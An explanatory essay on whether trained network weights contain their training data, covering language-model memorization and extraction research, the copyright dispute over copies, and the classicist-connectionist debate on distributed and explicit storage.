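# Do trained network weights contain their training data?

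## Weights, training data and four senses of "contain"

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by trial and correction on a large body of examples, and they then stay fixed while people use the model. A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of weights or more and is trained on books, web pages, computer code and other text. Its weights form an ordinary computer file, which anyone who has it can copy. Some companies publish theirs for download, as Meta does with its Llama models. Courts, as well as engineers and philosophers, are now considering whether such a file contains its training text. People who agree on most of the technical facts still give opposite answers, partly because "contain" can mean several things.

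### How training changes the weights

*Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2025) gives the example of a company that uses a straight line to predict its sales from its advertising budget: sales = a × advertising + b. Training starts with arbitrary values for the two weights, a and b, and adjusts them until the predictions are as close as possible to past records. If the records show sales of 11, 15 and 25 for budgets of 1, 2 and 3, the best-fitting line has a = 7 and b = 3, and predicts sales of 10, 17 and 24. The three records determine the two weights, but nobody could work back from 7 and 3 to 11, 15 and 25.

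With a third weight, the formula becomes sales = a × advertising² + b × advertising + c, and training can find a curve that passes through every record, with a = 3, b = −5 and c = 13. The formula then gives the exact sales figure for a budget of 1, 2 or 3. But no single weight stores a given figure. If the last sales figure had been 27 instead of 25, all three weights would have been different, at 4, −8 and 15.

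Language models go through the same procedure with text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each with its own number. Given a run of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one, and training compares those probabilities with the token that really came next. The penalty, or loss, is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the right token. It is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Each weight w then takes a small step in whichever direction reduces the loss:

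new w = old w − η × (∂loss/∂w)

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

The Copyright Office's illustration uses a line from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". After "There are few", a training step adjusts the weights to make "people" slightly more likely. When training reaches a passage in a Lemony Snicket novel that begins "There are few sights sadder than a ruined book", it adjusts many of the same weights again, this time to make "sights" more likely. A weight's final value is its starting value plus the sum of all such adjustments over trillions of tokens, and the individual adjustments can't be read from that total.

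That is why nobody can read a sentence off the file by eye. In *The Files Are in the Computer*, an essay on memorization for lawyers, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025) imagine printing the weights of an image model on enough paper to fill a research library. Nobody could see a picture in the pages. They add that the same is true of a PDF or a JPEG, whose bytes are unrecognizable until a program displays them. The illegibility of weights is therefore very little evidence about whether they contain training data.

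Cooper and Grimmelmann write that the patterns a model learns can be "highly abstract, highly specific, or anywhere in between", so the common claim that a model learns only "patterns" doesn't settle much either. The loss falls when the model gives the right token a higher probability, whether it does so by learning grammar or by closely fitting that particular sentence. One pattern is that English adjectives tend to precede nouns. Another is that "regarded" follows "widely" in the opening sentence of *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*. A model that learns enough patterns as specific as the second one can reproduce the works of Douglas Adams.

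### Generation probability

How closely a model has fitted a particular passage is something one can measure. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, define the generation probability of a passage as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one computed after the prompt (the text that the user supplies) and all the earlier tokens of the passage:

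P(y₁ … yₙ | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | prompt, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

A passage of 50 tokens is roughly one long English sentence. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, the whole passage has a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.6, and will appear in about three of every five samples. If the probability is 0.5 per token, the passage has a probability of 0.5⁵⁰, or about 9 in 10¹⁶, and in practice, sampling will never produce it. Yet 0.5 per token is far better than blind guessing, which would be right once in 100,000 times with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

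In real passages, some words are much easier to predict than others. In a test cited by the U.S. Copyright Office, Giorgio Franceschelli and colleagues gave Llama 3 the first word of Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The model assigned a probability of 20% to "green" and more than 90% to each later word. Multiplying these gives at least a one-in-seven chance of completing the sentence from its first word.

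The result also depends on the decoding rule, the procedure that picks each token from the model's probabilities. Many systems pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, which is why the same prompt can give different answers. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a given prompt produces a passage either every time or never. With the same weights, a 50-token passage whose tokens each have a probability of 0.51 will come out every time under greedy decoding, because no other token can have a probability above 0.49, but only about twice in 10¹⁵ tries under random sampling.

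### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

A model can be highly likely to generate a text without having retained it from training, because the prompt asks it to repeat the text or because the text is easy to predict. When Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public, to repeat 3,000 sequences from its training data and 3,000 from outside it, the model repeated both sets at the same rate. They therefore call a training sequence memorized only when the model gives it a probability too high for general predictability to explain, which is a sign that the weights encode that specific sequence. Extraction means getting the model to output a memorized sequence by prompting it. A sequence can be memorized even if no prompt tried so far has extracted it.

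Cooper and Grimmelmann define the terms a little differently and take the user's purpose into account. They say a model has memorized a piece of training data when it is possible to reconstruct from the model, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. Regurgitation occurs when the model generates such a copy as output, and extraction is regurgitation that a user deliberately causes. Memorization happens during training and is a property of the weights, while regurgitation and extraction happen later and reveal it. One user got an image generator to produce a picture of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. This counts as none of the three because, although Vader is recognizable, no such picture existed for the model to copy.

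### The dispute over copies

Companies that build these models have denied that the training data is in them. Google told the U.S. Copyright Office that there is "no copy of the training data" in the model itself. OpenAI called weights "large strings of numbers" that reflect statistical relationships among tokens. In a January 2024 court filing quoted by Cooper and Grimmelmann, Anthropic said its model stores parameters (another word for weights), "not the texts of the training data".

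Cooper and Grimmelmann hold that when a model has memorized something, "the memorized training data are in the model". They argue by elimination that the information must have been in the weights, because the model produced a near-exact copy that the prompt did not supply, out of an immense number of possible outputs. Nicholas Carlini, who helped lead the first studies to extract training data from large models, makes the same inference about an image generator that, when prompted with a woman's name, produces a particular photograph of her from its training set. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (2025), he writes that the only possible explanation is that the model has the picture "somewhere internally stored". OpenAI told the Copyright Office that memorization does occur, though rarely, and called it a bug.

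The economist Tyler Cowen ridiculed this kind of inference. He argued that if you measure a toothpick precisely enough and convert its length to binary and then to English, you can find today's *New York Times* in it, provided you know exactly where to look. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that you can find any text in a toothpick this way, because the instructions for looking contain all the information. Extracting something from a model is informative, they say, because most things can't be extracted. I think they are right, but this means that anyone who claims an extraction has to show that the text came from the model and not from the instructions, and published methods have not always done so. Cooper and colleagues tested a method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence. With it, they got Llama 2 to output a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky,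 but also a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training ended.

A more careful objection grants that the information is there and denies that it amounts to a copy. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, point to an encrypted PDF whose key nobody has. It holds as much information about the document as the readable version does, yet arguably it is no copy. They also compare a hard drive that stores a file with one from which someone has deleted the file, but from which an expert with prior knowledge could rebuild it. Extraction, in their view, resembles the expert's work: noisy, unreliable and dependent on what the person brings to it. How well this fits varies with the case. It has some force when the prompt is long or comes out of an elaborate search. It has much less when, as Lemley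 and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, report, a snippet from the opening of the first Harry Potter novel is enough to make Llama 3.1 70B output nearly the whole book. (Cooper is an author of three of the works cited here in favour of memorization in the weights, so those three are not independent voices. Carlini wrote his piece alone.)

### Four things "contain" can mean

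Much of this disagreement is about which of four claims is at stake.

- *Local storage*: an identifiable part of the weights holds the item, and someone could remove that part without disturbing other items.
- *Recoverability*: someone can produce a near-exact copy of the item from the model without supplying the copy to it.
- *Dependence*: the model differs measurably because the item was in its training data.
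- *Usable knowledge*: the model can apply the information to varied questions, whatever wording it was trained on.

The sales example separates three of these senses. The straight line depends on the records, but no one can recover them from it. Anyone can recover all the records from the curve, although it stores none of them locally.

Suppose a language model can output an obscure poem word for word and can also correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia. The poem appeared on one web page in its training data, and the fact appeared on a thousand. The poem is recoverable, and the model depends on that one page because it could not recite the poem without having trained on it. But the model may be unable to identify the line before a given line or describe what the poem is about, so its usable knowledge of the poem may be slight. The model can use the fact about Canberra in a quiz,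 a travel plan or a translation, although perhaps none of the thousand pages is recoverable, and deleting any one of them would make no measurable difference. Neither the recitation nor the correct answer is evidence of local storage, since neither shows where in the weights the information is stored, or whether it is stored in any one place.

Anthropic's statement appears next to a denial that Claude uses its training texts as a database, and it can be read as denying local storage. Cooper and Grimmelmann claim only that memorized items can be recovered, which is compatible with that reading. Google's sentence is broader and harder to reconcile with Cooper and Grimmelmann's claim.

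### Databases, compressed files and human memory

A model is like a database in that it can hold information that nobody ever retrieves. Google Books holds scans of whole books but permanently withholds some pages from its search results, and Cooper and Grimmelmann liken those pages to text that a model has memorized but never outputs. Similarly, a chatbot's refusal to recite a song is weak evidence that the weights don't hold it, because a filter outside the model may have blocked the output. But models and databases differ in where they store information. A filing system gives each file its own part of the disk and keeps an index, so one can list the files, find one and delete it. A model has no index, and any weight may help represent many things, so a model trained on Disney comics need not have a "Scrooge McDuck" weight.

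Compression describes the mathematics more closely. Someone who already has the model needs about −log₂ P bits to specify a passage that the model generates with probability P. The 50-token passage takes 0.7 bits if each token has probability 0.99, and 50 bits if each has probability 0.5. Without a model, 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 take some 830 bits. A language model is therefore literally a compressor. But it would also shorten a fluent sentence written after its training ended, so, as Lemley and Cooper point out, a good compressor need not be an archive of its training data.

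The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a "blurry JPEG" of the web. Cooper and Grimmelmann amend this, saying that some parts of the picture are blurry and others are perfectly sharp. An average across the training data doesn't show this variation. In 2022 the head of Stability AI said his company had compressed two billion images into a file of two to four gigabytes. That is one or two bytes per image, far too little to store a picture, but a few images could still take up much more space than the average.

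The word "memorization" implies a comparison with human memory. The comparison helps distinguish recitation from knowledge, since a person can learn a prayer by heart in a language she doesn't understand. Lemley and Cooper still regret the word, because it suggests a student studying for an exam but refers only to a technical property of the weights. Carlini puts "knows" and "inside" in scare quotes for a similar reason.

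Haviv and colleagues use the comparison to argue the opposite. Researchers have reconstructed pictures from brain scans of people looking at them, and nobody concludes that the brain holds a copy of the picture. Lemley and Cooper answer that in those experiments a second system, itself trained on images, fills in what the scan lacks, whereas in extraction the model itself generates the text. Their answer rules out a second system as the source of the text, but the prompt may still have supplied some of it, and how much has to be checked case by case.

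## The classicist–connectionist dispute over where a memory is stored

In the 1980s psychologists and philosophers argued over whether human memory works like a neural network. Classicists held that the mind works like a digital computer, which stores symbols and manipulates them by rules. Connectionists held that it works like a network of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit computes a number, its activation, from the activations of the units feeding into it, and the weight on a connection sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Activations change with every input, but weights change only in training. Many of the networks the two sides discussed had only a few dozen units. Both sides agreed that a trained network retains something, but they disagreed about whether a mind could keep its memories in that form. To argue the point, they had to say what it means to store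 one item separately from another, which local storage requires.

### A separate symbol for each fact

Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that a conventional computer needs "distinct symbolic expressions for each state of affairs that it can represent". Such a computer holds the sentences "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have fur" as two expressions, and a user can delete either and keep the other.

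This requirement doesn't specify where in the hardware the expressions are stored. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that the VAX, a common computer of the time, scattered the parts of an expression over many physical memory locations. A classical machine could even use registers that spread their contents over a region of space, or registers built out of neural networks. Connectionists had pointed out that brain damage rarely destroys one particular memory and spares the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that this is a fact about the brain's hardware and is compatible with separate symbols. They were right, and the same reasoning applies to a file of weights, where finding that an item involves thousands of scattered weights doesn't show that it isn't a distinct item.

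Storage was only one part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's case. Their main argument was that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Classicists explain this by saying that both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different order. On the tape of a classical machine, the expression "A&B" literally contains the expression "A", so a single rule for detaching a part works on every expression of that form. In a simple connectionist network, a unit labelled "A&B" may excite a unit labelled "A", but the labels are there for human readers, and neither unit is part of the other. Such a design would allow a mind that can infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q", and Fodor and Pylyshyn thought it obvious that no such minds exist.

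This argument concerns what a system can do with its information, so a network could fail the test and still retain every item it was trained on. Fodor and Pylyshyn also accept that a network can implement a classical machine, so a system made of units and weights could still contain separate symbols.

They also argue that a classical machine keeps its memory apart from its program, so an engineer can add memory without changing the program. In a network, the weights are the only long-term memory, and they also determine how the network processes every input. Changing the weights to remove a memory therefore risks changing how the network processes other inputs.

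### Many memories in the same weights

In *Distributed Representations* (1986), Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart presented a connectionist account of memory in which each item is a different pattern of activity over the same units. Storing an item means adjusting the weights until its pattern is stable, so that the units keep one another in the same state. Supplying part of the pattern later brings back the rest, because the active units drive the others. Patterns that are not active "do not exist anywhere", they wrote. The network can re-create them, but each weight helps to store many patterns, so nobody can point to where a given pattern is stored.

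A year earlier, McClelland and Rumelhart (1985), in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, had put the same idea in terms of traces. An event's trace is the change it makes to the weights, and the traces of different events are superimposed. They described the trace of a pattern as "something from which a replica of that pattern can be recreated", rather than a copy of it. Both sides of the present dispute over copies could accept that description, but Cooper and Grimmelmann would add that such a trace is a copy for legal purposes, which Haviv and colleagues would deny.

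The claim that inactive patterns exist nowhere is true of patterns of activity, but the information may still be there, just as a picture is still in a JPEG that no program is displaying.

Hinton and colleagues concluded that if recall means building whatever pattern best fits the cue, there is no sharp line between remembering and educated guessing. When a pattern occurs and the weights change to make it stable, recalling it later is genuine memory. But the changes that stored other patterns can also stabilize one that never occurred, and recalling that one is confabulation. The person remembering may be unable to tell the two apart.

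The same mechanism produces generalization. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it changes weights that also serve the similar pattern for gorillas, so it becomes more likely to respond that gorillas like onions too. If it later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike them, this tendency weakens. When the items are unrelated, the same spillover is harmful, and engineers call it interference. Hinton and colleagues note that a designer can eliminate interference by using orthogonal patterns, which don't overlap in the mathematical sense explained below, but the network then loses the useful generalization too.

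The word "distributed" covered two different ideas. One was spreading, in which an item is stored across many weights that serve no other item, as a photograph is spread over many pixels. The other was sharing, in which many items are stored in the same weights, as two photographs share the film in a double exposure. Van Gelder, in his dissertation *Distributed Representation* (1989), argued that sharing is the essential feature of distributed representation. He called it superposition, which he defined as "multiple contents represented over the same space". He concluded that such schemes are essentially incompatible with symbolic ones, whereas Hinton and colleagues had recommended them as a way of implementing symbolic schemes. Haybron (2000), in *The causal and explanatory role of information stored in connectionist networks*, also distinguished spreading from sharing. He argued that superposition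 is the cause of any problem with explaining what a network does by citing one particular stored item.

### A memory with four units

A memory small enough to work out by hand shows what superposition does and doesn't prevent. It has four units, each of which can be +1 or −1, and it stores two patterns:

p₁ = (1, 1, −1, −1)

p₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1)

To store a pattern, multiply each unit's value by every unit's value and add the sixteen products to the sixteen weights. The table of products is called the outer product of the pattern with itself, written ppᵀ. For p₁, the weight between units 1 and 2 gets 1 × 1 = 1. For p₂ it gets 1 × (−1) = −1. The total is 0. Doing this for every pair gives the full set of weights, W = p₁p₁ᵀ + p₂p₂ᵀ:

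| | from unit 1 | from unit 2 | from unit 3 | from unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to unit 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| to unit 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| to unit 3 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| to unit 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Both patterns contributed to every weight, including the eight that came out as zero.

To recall a pattern, each unit multiplies the incoming activations by its weights, adds them up and takes the sign of the total. Given p₁, the totals are (4, 4, −4, −4), whose signs are p₁ again. Given p₂, they are (4, −4, 4, −4), which gives p₂. A partial cue with units 1 and 2 set to 1 and the others to 0 gives (2, 2, −2, −2), whose signs are the complete p₁. With only unit 1 set to 1, the totals are (2, 0, 0, −2), which are nonzero only where the two patterns agree. McClelland and Rumelhart emphasized this last effect because it produces general knowledge from only the superposed traces of particular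 events.

The pattern (1, −1, −1, 1), which nobody stored, gives totals of zero everywhere, so the memory doesn't simply repeat whatever it receives. But −p₁, or (−1, −1, 1, 1), which nobody stored either, gives (−4, −4, 4, 4) and is as stable as p₁. Storing −p₁ instead of p₁ would have produced the same sixteen weights, because the product of two negatives is positive. Nobody can therefore tell from the weights which of the two was in the training data. The pattern −p₁ is a confabulation in Hinton and colleagues' sense, and it shows why reproducing a pattern doesn't prove that the pattern was in the training data.

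Subtracting p₁p₁ᵀ from the weights leaves p₂p₂ᵀ, exactly the weights of a memory that had only ever stored p₂. This memory returns zeros when given p₁ and still returns (4, −4, 4, −4) when given p₂. The subtraction changed all sixteen weights, so no subset of them held p₁, but it still erased p₁ and left p₂ intact. Superposed storage therefore does not by itself prevent removal.

This easy removal depends on two conditions. One is that whoever subtracts p₁ already has it, because the weights alone don't show which patterns were stored. The same table is also twice the sum of the outer products of (1, 0, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1, 0), each with itself, so someone who didn't know that stored patterns contain only +1 and −1 could mistake those two vectors for the original items.

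The other condition is that storage was plain addition. McClelland and Rumelhart's own model uses an error-correcting rule, which changes the weights only to the extent that the memory's response to a pattern is still wrong. A simple version is:

change in W = ¼ × (p − Wp) × pᵀ

Here Wp is the memory's response to p before signs are taken. Starting from zero weights, one application of the rule to p₁ gives W = ¼p₁p₁ᵀ, which returns p₁ exactly. Suppose the next pattern is q = (1, 1, 1, −1), which agrees with p₁ in three places out of four. The memory already returns ½p₁ for q, so the rule stores only the difference, q − ½p₁. If we then subtract the change that p₁ made, the memory returns (0.5, 0.5, 1.5, −0.5) for q, whereas a memory that had learned only q would return (1, 1, 1, −1). Subtraction removes the change made for p₁, but the change made for q still depends on p₁. Language models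 also learn by correcting errors, over trillions of tokens, so even with a complete record of the changes that one document made, subtracting them wouldn't undo the document's effects on later learning.

### Networks A and B

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if human memory uses superposed storage, then beliefs do not exist, just as phlogiston turned out not to exist. They took no position on whether human memory does work this way, so critics who thought the networks too small or too slow to learn new facts did not challenge their argument.

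Their reasoning starts from what ordinary psychology assumes about beliefs. One assumption is that a person can gain or lose a single belief. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Another is that one belief can have an effect while a related one has none. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he stayed at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed and that the train is out of service, so he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on what he knows about the hotel, the train, or both, and ordinary psychology assumes that one of these answers is correct.

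They built Network A to show a memory that breaks these assumptions. It had 16 input units, four hidden units between input and output, and one output unit. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network had 68 weights and five biases (adjustable numbers added to a unit's total input). Each proposition was coded as 16 binary digits, eight for the animal and eight for the property, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. They trained the network on 16 propositions, ten true ones such as "Fish have gills" and six false ones such as "Fish have legs", until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one.

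The network also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", though neither was in its training set. A correct answer therefore did not show that training had stored the proposition.

Ramsey and colleagues argued that no distinct part of Network A represents any single proposition. Many weights, biases and hidden units take part in every answer, and each of them bears on many propositions. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a role in a given answer. They contrasted this with a semantic network, an older kind of memory model in which each proposition has its own node with labelled links to the concepts in it, so a researcher can remove one proposition by deleting its node.

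They then trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, anyone could point to the added proposition, but Networks A and B differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to it. Two networks trained on identical propositions from different random starting weights would also differ throughout, and the paper doesn't mention whether A and B began from the same weights, which weakens the comparison.

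The input codes raise a further difficulty. Every property listed for dogs or cats has at least four ones in its eight-digit code, and every property listed for fish has at most three. All seventeen propositions therefore follow from one rule: dogs and cats have the properties with four or more ones, and fish have the rest. The rule also gives the correct answers about cats' legs and scales. A network that had learned it would not have needed to store sixteen separate facts, so it would be no surprise that nobody could find sixteen separate parts. It is unknown whether Network A learned this rule, but an example that one rule can summarize is a poor guide to how networks hold arbitrary items, such as telephone numbers or lines of verse.

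The codes also make it possible to alter the seventeenth proposition, "Fish have eggs", alone, although it was supposed to have no separable place in the network. It turns on two input units that are off for the other sixteen propositions. An input unit that is off contributes nothing, so the eight weights leading from those two units don't affect the other sixteen answers. Someone could reset these weights so that the hidden units respond to "Fish have eggs" exactly as they respond to "Fish have legs". Network B would then reject "Fish have eggs" and answer everything else as before. This is an accident of the coding, and it wouldn't work for "Dogs have fur", whose input units all serve other propositions too. It also leaves in place whatever changes the seventeenth proposition made to the shared weights during training.

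### Whether the propositions are separate after all

Ramsey and colleagues expected critics to say that their networks do store propositions separately, in some way that is hard to see. They answered three versions of this objection.

In one version, the critic points to a word processor. The computer may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, so that nobody looking at the memory could say where the sentence is. But someone who understood the system well enough could erase that sentence and leave all the others untouched. By this practical test, an item is discretely stored if it can be erased alone. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that they had no proof that their networks lacked such a hidden scheme. They said their argument "would be seriously undermined" if somebody found one, but insisted that it was up to the critic to find it.

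In another version, the critic identifies the stored proposition with the activations of the four hidden units. When Network A was given "Dogs have fur", these activations were (21, 75, 73, 12), and each proposition has its own point in this four-dimensional space. Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it, whereas a network has only one pattern of activation at a time, and it has the pattern for a proposition only while someone is presenting that proposition. The reply is sound, and it applies equally to a file of weights on a disk, which has no activations.

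The last version identifies the belief with the network's disposition to produce that pattern. The disposition persists when the network is idle, just as a dry sugar cube is still soluble. Ramsey and colleagues granted that dispositions last but denied that they are separate, because the same weights underlie all of them. Nobody can therefore say that the disposition for the hotel played a part in Clouseau's inference while the one for the train did not.

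The four-unit memory shows that this last step doesn't hold in general. Its response to p₁ is the sum of two contributions, one from each trace:

Wp₁ = p₁(p₁ · p₁) + p₂(p₂ · p₁) = 4p₁ + 0

The dot means multiplying the patterns unit by unit and adding up the results. For p₂ and p₁ the result is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, which makes them orthogonal. So although the two traces share every weight, the trace of p₁ produces the whole response and the trace of p₂ contributes nothing. If the patterns overlapped, both traces would contribute, in proportions that could be calculated. So even when memories are superposed, there can be a fact about which one produced a response.

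### The replies of the critics

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, attacked the same assumption. As they describe it, Ramsey and colleagues suppose that if the units and connections encoding one item are active, then every item encoded in them is active too. Their counterexample was a network that Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, reports is distributed and very simple, and lets one add or delete a single item.

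A defender of the original argument can object that no feature of such a network is really both discrete and distributed. That may be a fair complaint about a particular design, but it fails against the four-unit memory, where the trace of p₁ shares every weight with the trace of p₂ and can still be erased alone. Forster and Saidel's reply, the strongest of the four considered here, refutes the general claim that shared weights rule out separate items. But it does not show that a network with hidden units, trained by correcting errors, stores its items separably.

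Ramsey and colleagues infer that a proposition's representation plays no causal role because no separate part of the network represents it. Egan points out that they never argue for this step. She compares beliefs with the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which geneticists treat as a distinct cause of the disease even though the complex of molecules that makes it up may have no distinct role in biochemistry. She adds that classicists have a storage problem too. People have far too many beliefs for each to have its own expression, so classicists suppose that the mind stores a core and derives the rest, but they haven't explained how. Her argument succeeds as a defence of beliefs but settles less about a file of weights. An auditor who wants to remove one document from a model needs a procedure for doing so, and a higher-level description that treats the document as a separate item doesn't supply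 one.

Smolensky, a leading theorist of connectionism, had himself stressed how hard it is to locate anything in these systems. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) he held that their variables stand for fine-grained features below the level of everyday concepts, and noted that when such a network fails, one can't in general trace the failure to a particular part. But he also wrote a reply to Ramsey and colleagues, *On the projectable predicates of connectionist psychology* (1991), subtitled "A case for belief". Its title refers to another of their arguments, that countless different networks could store the information that dogs have fur, but would share nothing that a connectionist could describe and use in scientific laws. They called such a collection "a chaotically disjunctive set".

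Simple networks of this sort do share an easily identified property. A network without hidden units might answer "true" when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. If each possible setting of its weights is a point in space, the settings that give "true" for "Dogs have fur" are exactly those on one side of a flat boundary. With hidden units, the boundary is curved but still definite. Ramsey and colleagues could fairly answer that this only redescribes the networks' behaviour. To support laws, the shared property would have to predict something further, such as what the networks will learn easily next. This reply therefore meets the charge that there is no common property, but it leaves open whether the property is useful and does not show where an item is stored or how to remove it.

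The philosopher Andy Clark stopped looking for separate items and changed the account of belief instead. According to Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, Clark follows Daniel Dennett in holding that people who talk about beliefs in the ordinary way are not making claims about inner mechanisms. On this view, anything is a believer if people can reliably predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, whatever is inside. Clark accepts that beliefs therefore need not be causes in any straightforward sense. To exclude robots that run on enormous look-up tables, he adds that a believer must be able to judge that it has misapplied a concept, and must sometimes have conscious experiences involving that concept.

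Stich replied that his cat surely can't judge that it has misapplied a concept, yet many members of his family would insist that it has beliefs. He also conceded that philosophers on all sides, himself included, had made claims about what ordinary people think without asking any. Even if Clark is right about belief, his answer has no bearing on storage, because it is compatible both with a network that stores every item separately and with one that stores no item separately.

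None of these replies could show whether a given trained network stores its items separately. To test that, researchers have to try to erase one item and then check all the others. Ramsey and colleagues could have done this with the sixteen propositions in Network A, and researchers have since tried it with single facts in language models.

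## Philosophical tests for whether information is explicitly stored

A printed multiplication table, a written rule for multiplying and the circuits of a calculator can all give 56 as the answer to 7 × 8, but only the table has an entry for that answer that someone could delete. From the 1980s onward, philosophers tried to say which ways of holding information count as explicit, meaning that the information is in a form the system can use directly. Some of their tests examine the structure of what a system holds, while others examine how easily the system can use it, and the two kinds often give different results for weights.

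### Explicit, implicit and tacit

Daniel Dennett's essay *Styles of Mental Representation* (1982) distinguishes three ways of representing something, which *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) explains with examples. A system represents something explicitly when it contains a physical object with that content, such as a sentence or a table entry, and can interpret and use it. It represents implicitly whatever follows logically from its explicit representations. If it holds the sentences "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears", it implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if nobody has ever thought about its ears. A system represents something tacitly through the way it is built. Dennett's example is a pocket calculator, which answers 4 to 2 + 2 without looking up the sum or consulting a rule, because its engineers gave it circuits that behave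 as arithmetic requires.

Dennett also told a story about a chess program designer who complained of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful, because an opponent could usually chase that queen around the board, but nothing in the program had the content "I should get my queen out early." Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, worked out several ways the story could be true.

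The program might build the goal as it runs. A rule to deploy the highest-rated piece doesn't mention the queen, but applying it in the opening would produce the explicit goal "deploy the queen". Cummins found this possibility boring and looked for cases in which the program never forms such a goal.

Suppose the program considers its lowest-rated pieces first and the queen only when no other move scores well enough. If the programmer tuned the scoring to reward aggression, with the later stages of the game in mind, few opening moves score well and the program turns to the queen too soon. The information is in the order of operations. Cummins compares this to a repair program that checks capacitors only after verifying the power supply. When it checks the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply works but no record of it.

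The flaw might also be partly due to the opponents. If the program's tactics leave its knights exposed, and good players exploit this until only the queen can protect them, the program will repeatedly bring its queen out early. Cummins compares this to directions to his house made up of left turns, right turns and a parked car. The directions carry information about where he lives, but nobody could work out the location from them without a map or the actual streets.

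Finally, the program might contain the instruction to deploy the queen early. Cummins denies that even this program believes it should do so. It executes the instruction but can't reason from it or weigh evidence against it, just as a rubber band stretches when pulled without knowing any rule about stretching. The instruction may be stored in a file on disk, but a separate piece of software, the interpreter, reads that file and runs the program.

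A weights file is similar. The software that runs a language model reads the value of each weight from the file, say 0.013, and the file represents that number explicitly. The model doesn't look up facts or verses in the file. Information that shows up only in how the weights shape the computation is inexplicit by Cummins's standard, and he would not call it knowledge. Spitzer uses the word "representation" more broadly. She argues that a calculator's circuits represent how to do arithmetic, because they carry that information and have the function of carrying it. Both accept that the information is in the system.

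A network can store a text tacitly and still hold all of its detail. Tacit storage does require less information in arithmetic, where a calculator can add any of 10¹⁶ pairs of eight-digit numbers without a table of that size because a short rule generates all the sums. But no short rule generates a particular poem. If a network produces a long poem word for word from a short cue, the detail has to be in the network in some form.

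### How cheaply a system can use what it holds

Jerry Fodor held that information is explicit when the syntactic features of a representation encode it, much as letters and their order encode the information in a printed sentence. *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) contrasts this structural view with a rival that began with *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (Kirsh, 1990). Kirsh thought that philosophers had taken their idea of explicitness from written words, which have a definite place, keep their meaning when moved, mean something definite, and are immediately intelligible to anyone who knows the language. He gave most weight to the last property, writing that explicitness "really concerns how quickly information can be accessed, retrieved", or otherwise used.

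On Kirsh's approach, an expression makes explicit what a reader can get from it with almost no work. The expressions 391 and 17 × 23 stand for the same number but make different facts about it explicit. A reader can see at a glance that 391 is less than 400, but has to work to find its prime factors. The expression 17 × 23 shows the prime factors, but the reader has to multiply them to compare the number with 400.

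Kirsh proposed that a system holds information explicitly if it can retrieve it in constant time, meaning in a number of steps that doesn't grow with the size of the task. Robert Hadley objected in 1995 that this would exclude virtually every sentence of a natural language. Long sentences generally take more steps to parse than short ones, yet a printed sentence is the standard example of explicit information. Hadley also argued that ordinary talk of "explicit" and "implicit" was less confused than Kirsh claimed, and offered definitions meant to preserve it.

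His objection defeats the constant-time rule but not Kirsh's main idea. A looser rule could let the number of steps grow modestly with the length of the sentence. Explicitness would then come in degrees. Martínez and Ezquerro treat it as a continuous dimension in *Explicitness With Psychological Ground* (1998), but they keep a requirement about structure.

Andy Clark went further than Kirsh and dropped the requirement of a distinct physical structure. He proposed judging explicitness on two scales, how easily the system can use the information and how many kinds of use it can make of it. Items superposed in a network's weights can then be explicit. Steiner objects that this confuses information a system could use with information it is using now. He defines a system as representing something explicitly at a given moment only if it contains, at that moment, a distinct structure whose function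 is to carry that information. The structure may overlap with others, but not completely. Weights that store many items in full superposition therefore represent none of them explicitly, although Steiner grants that they affect what the system does.

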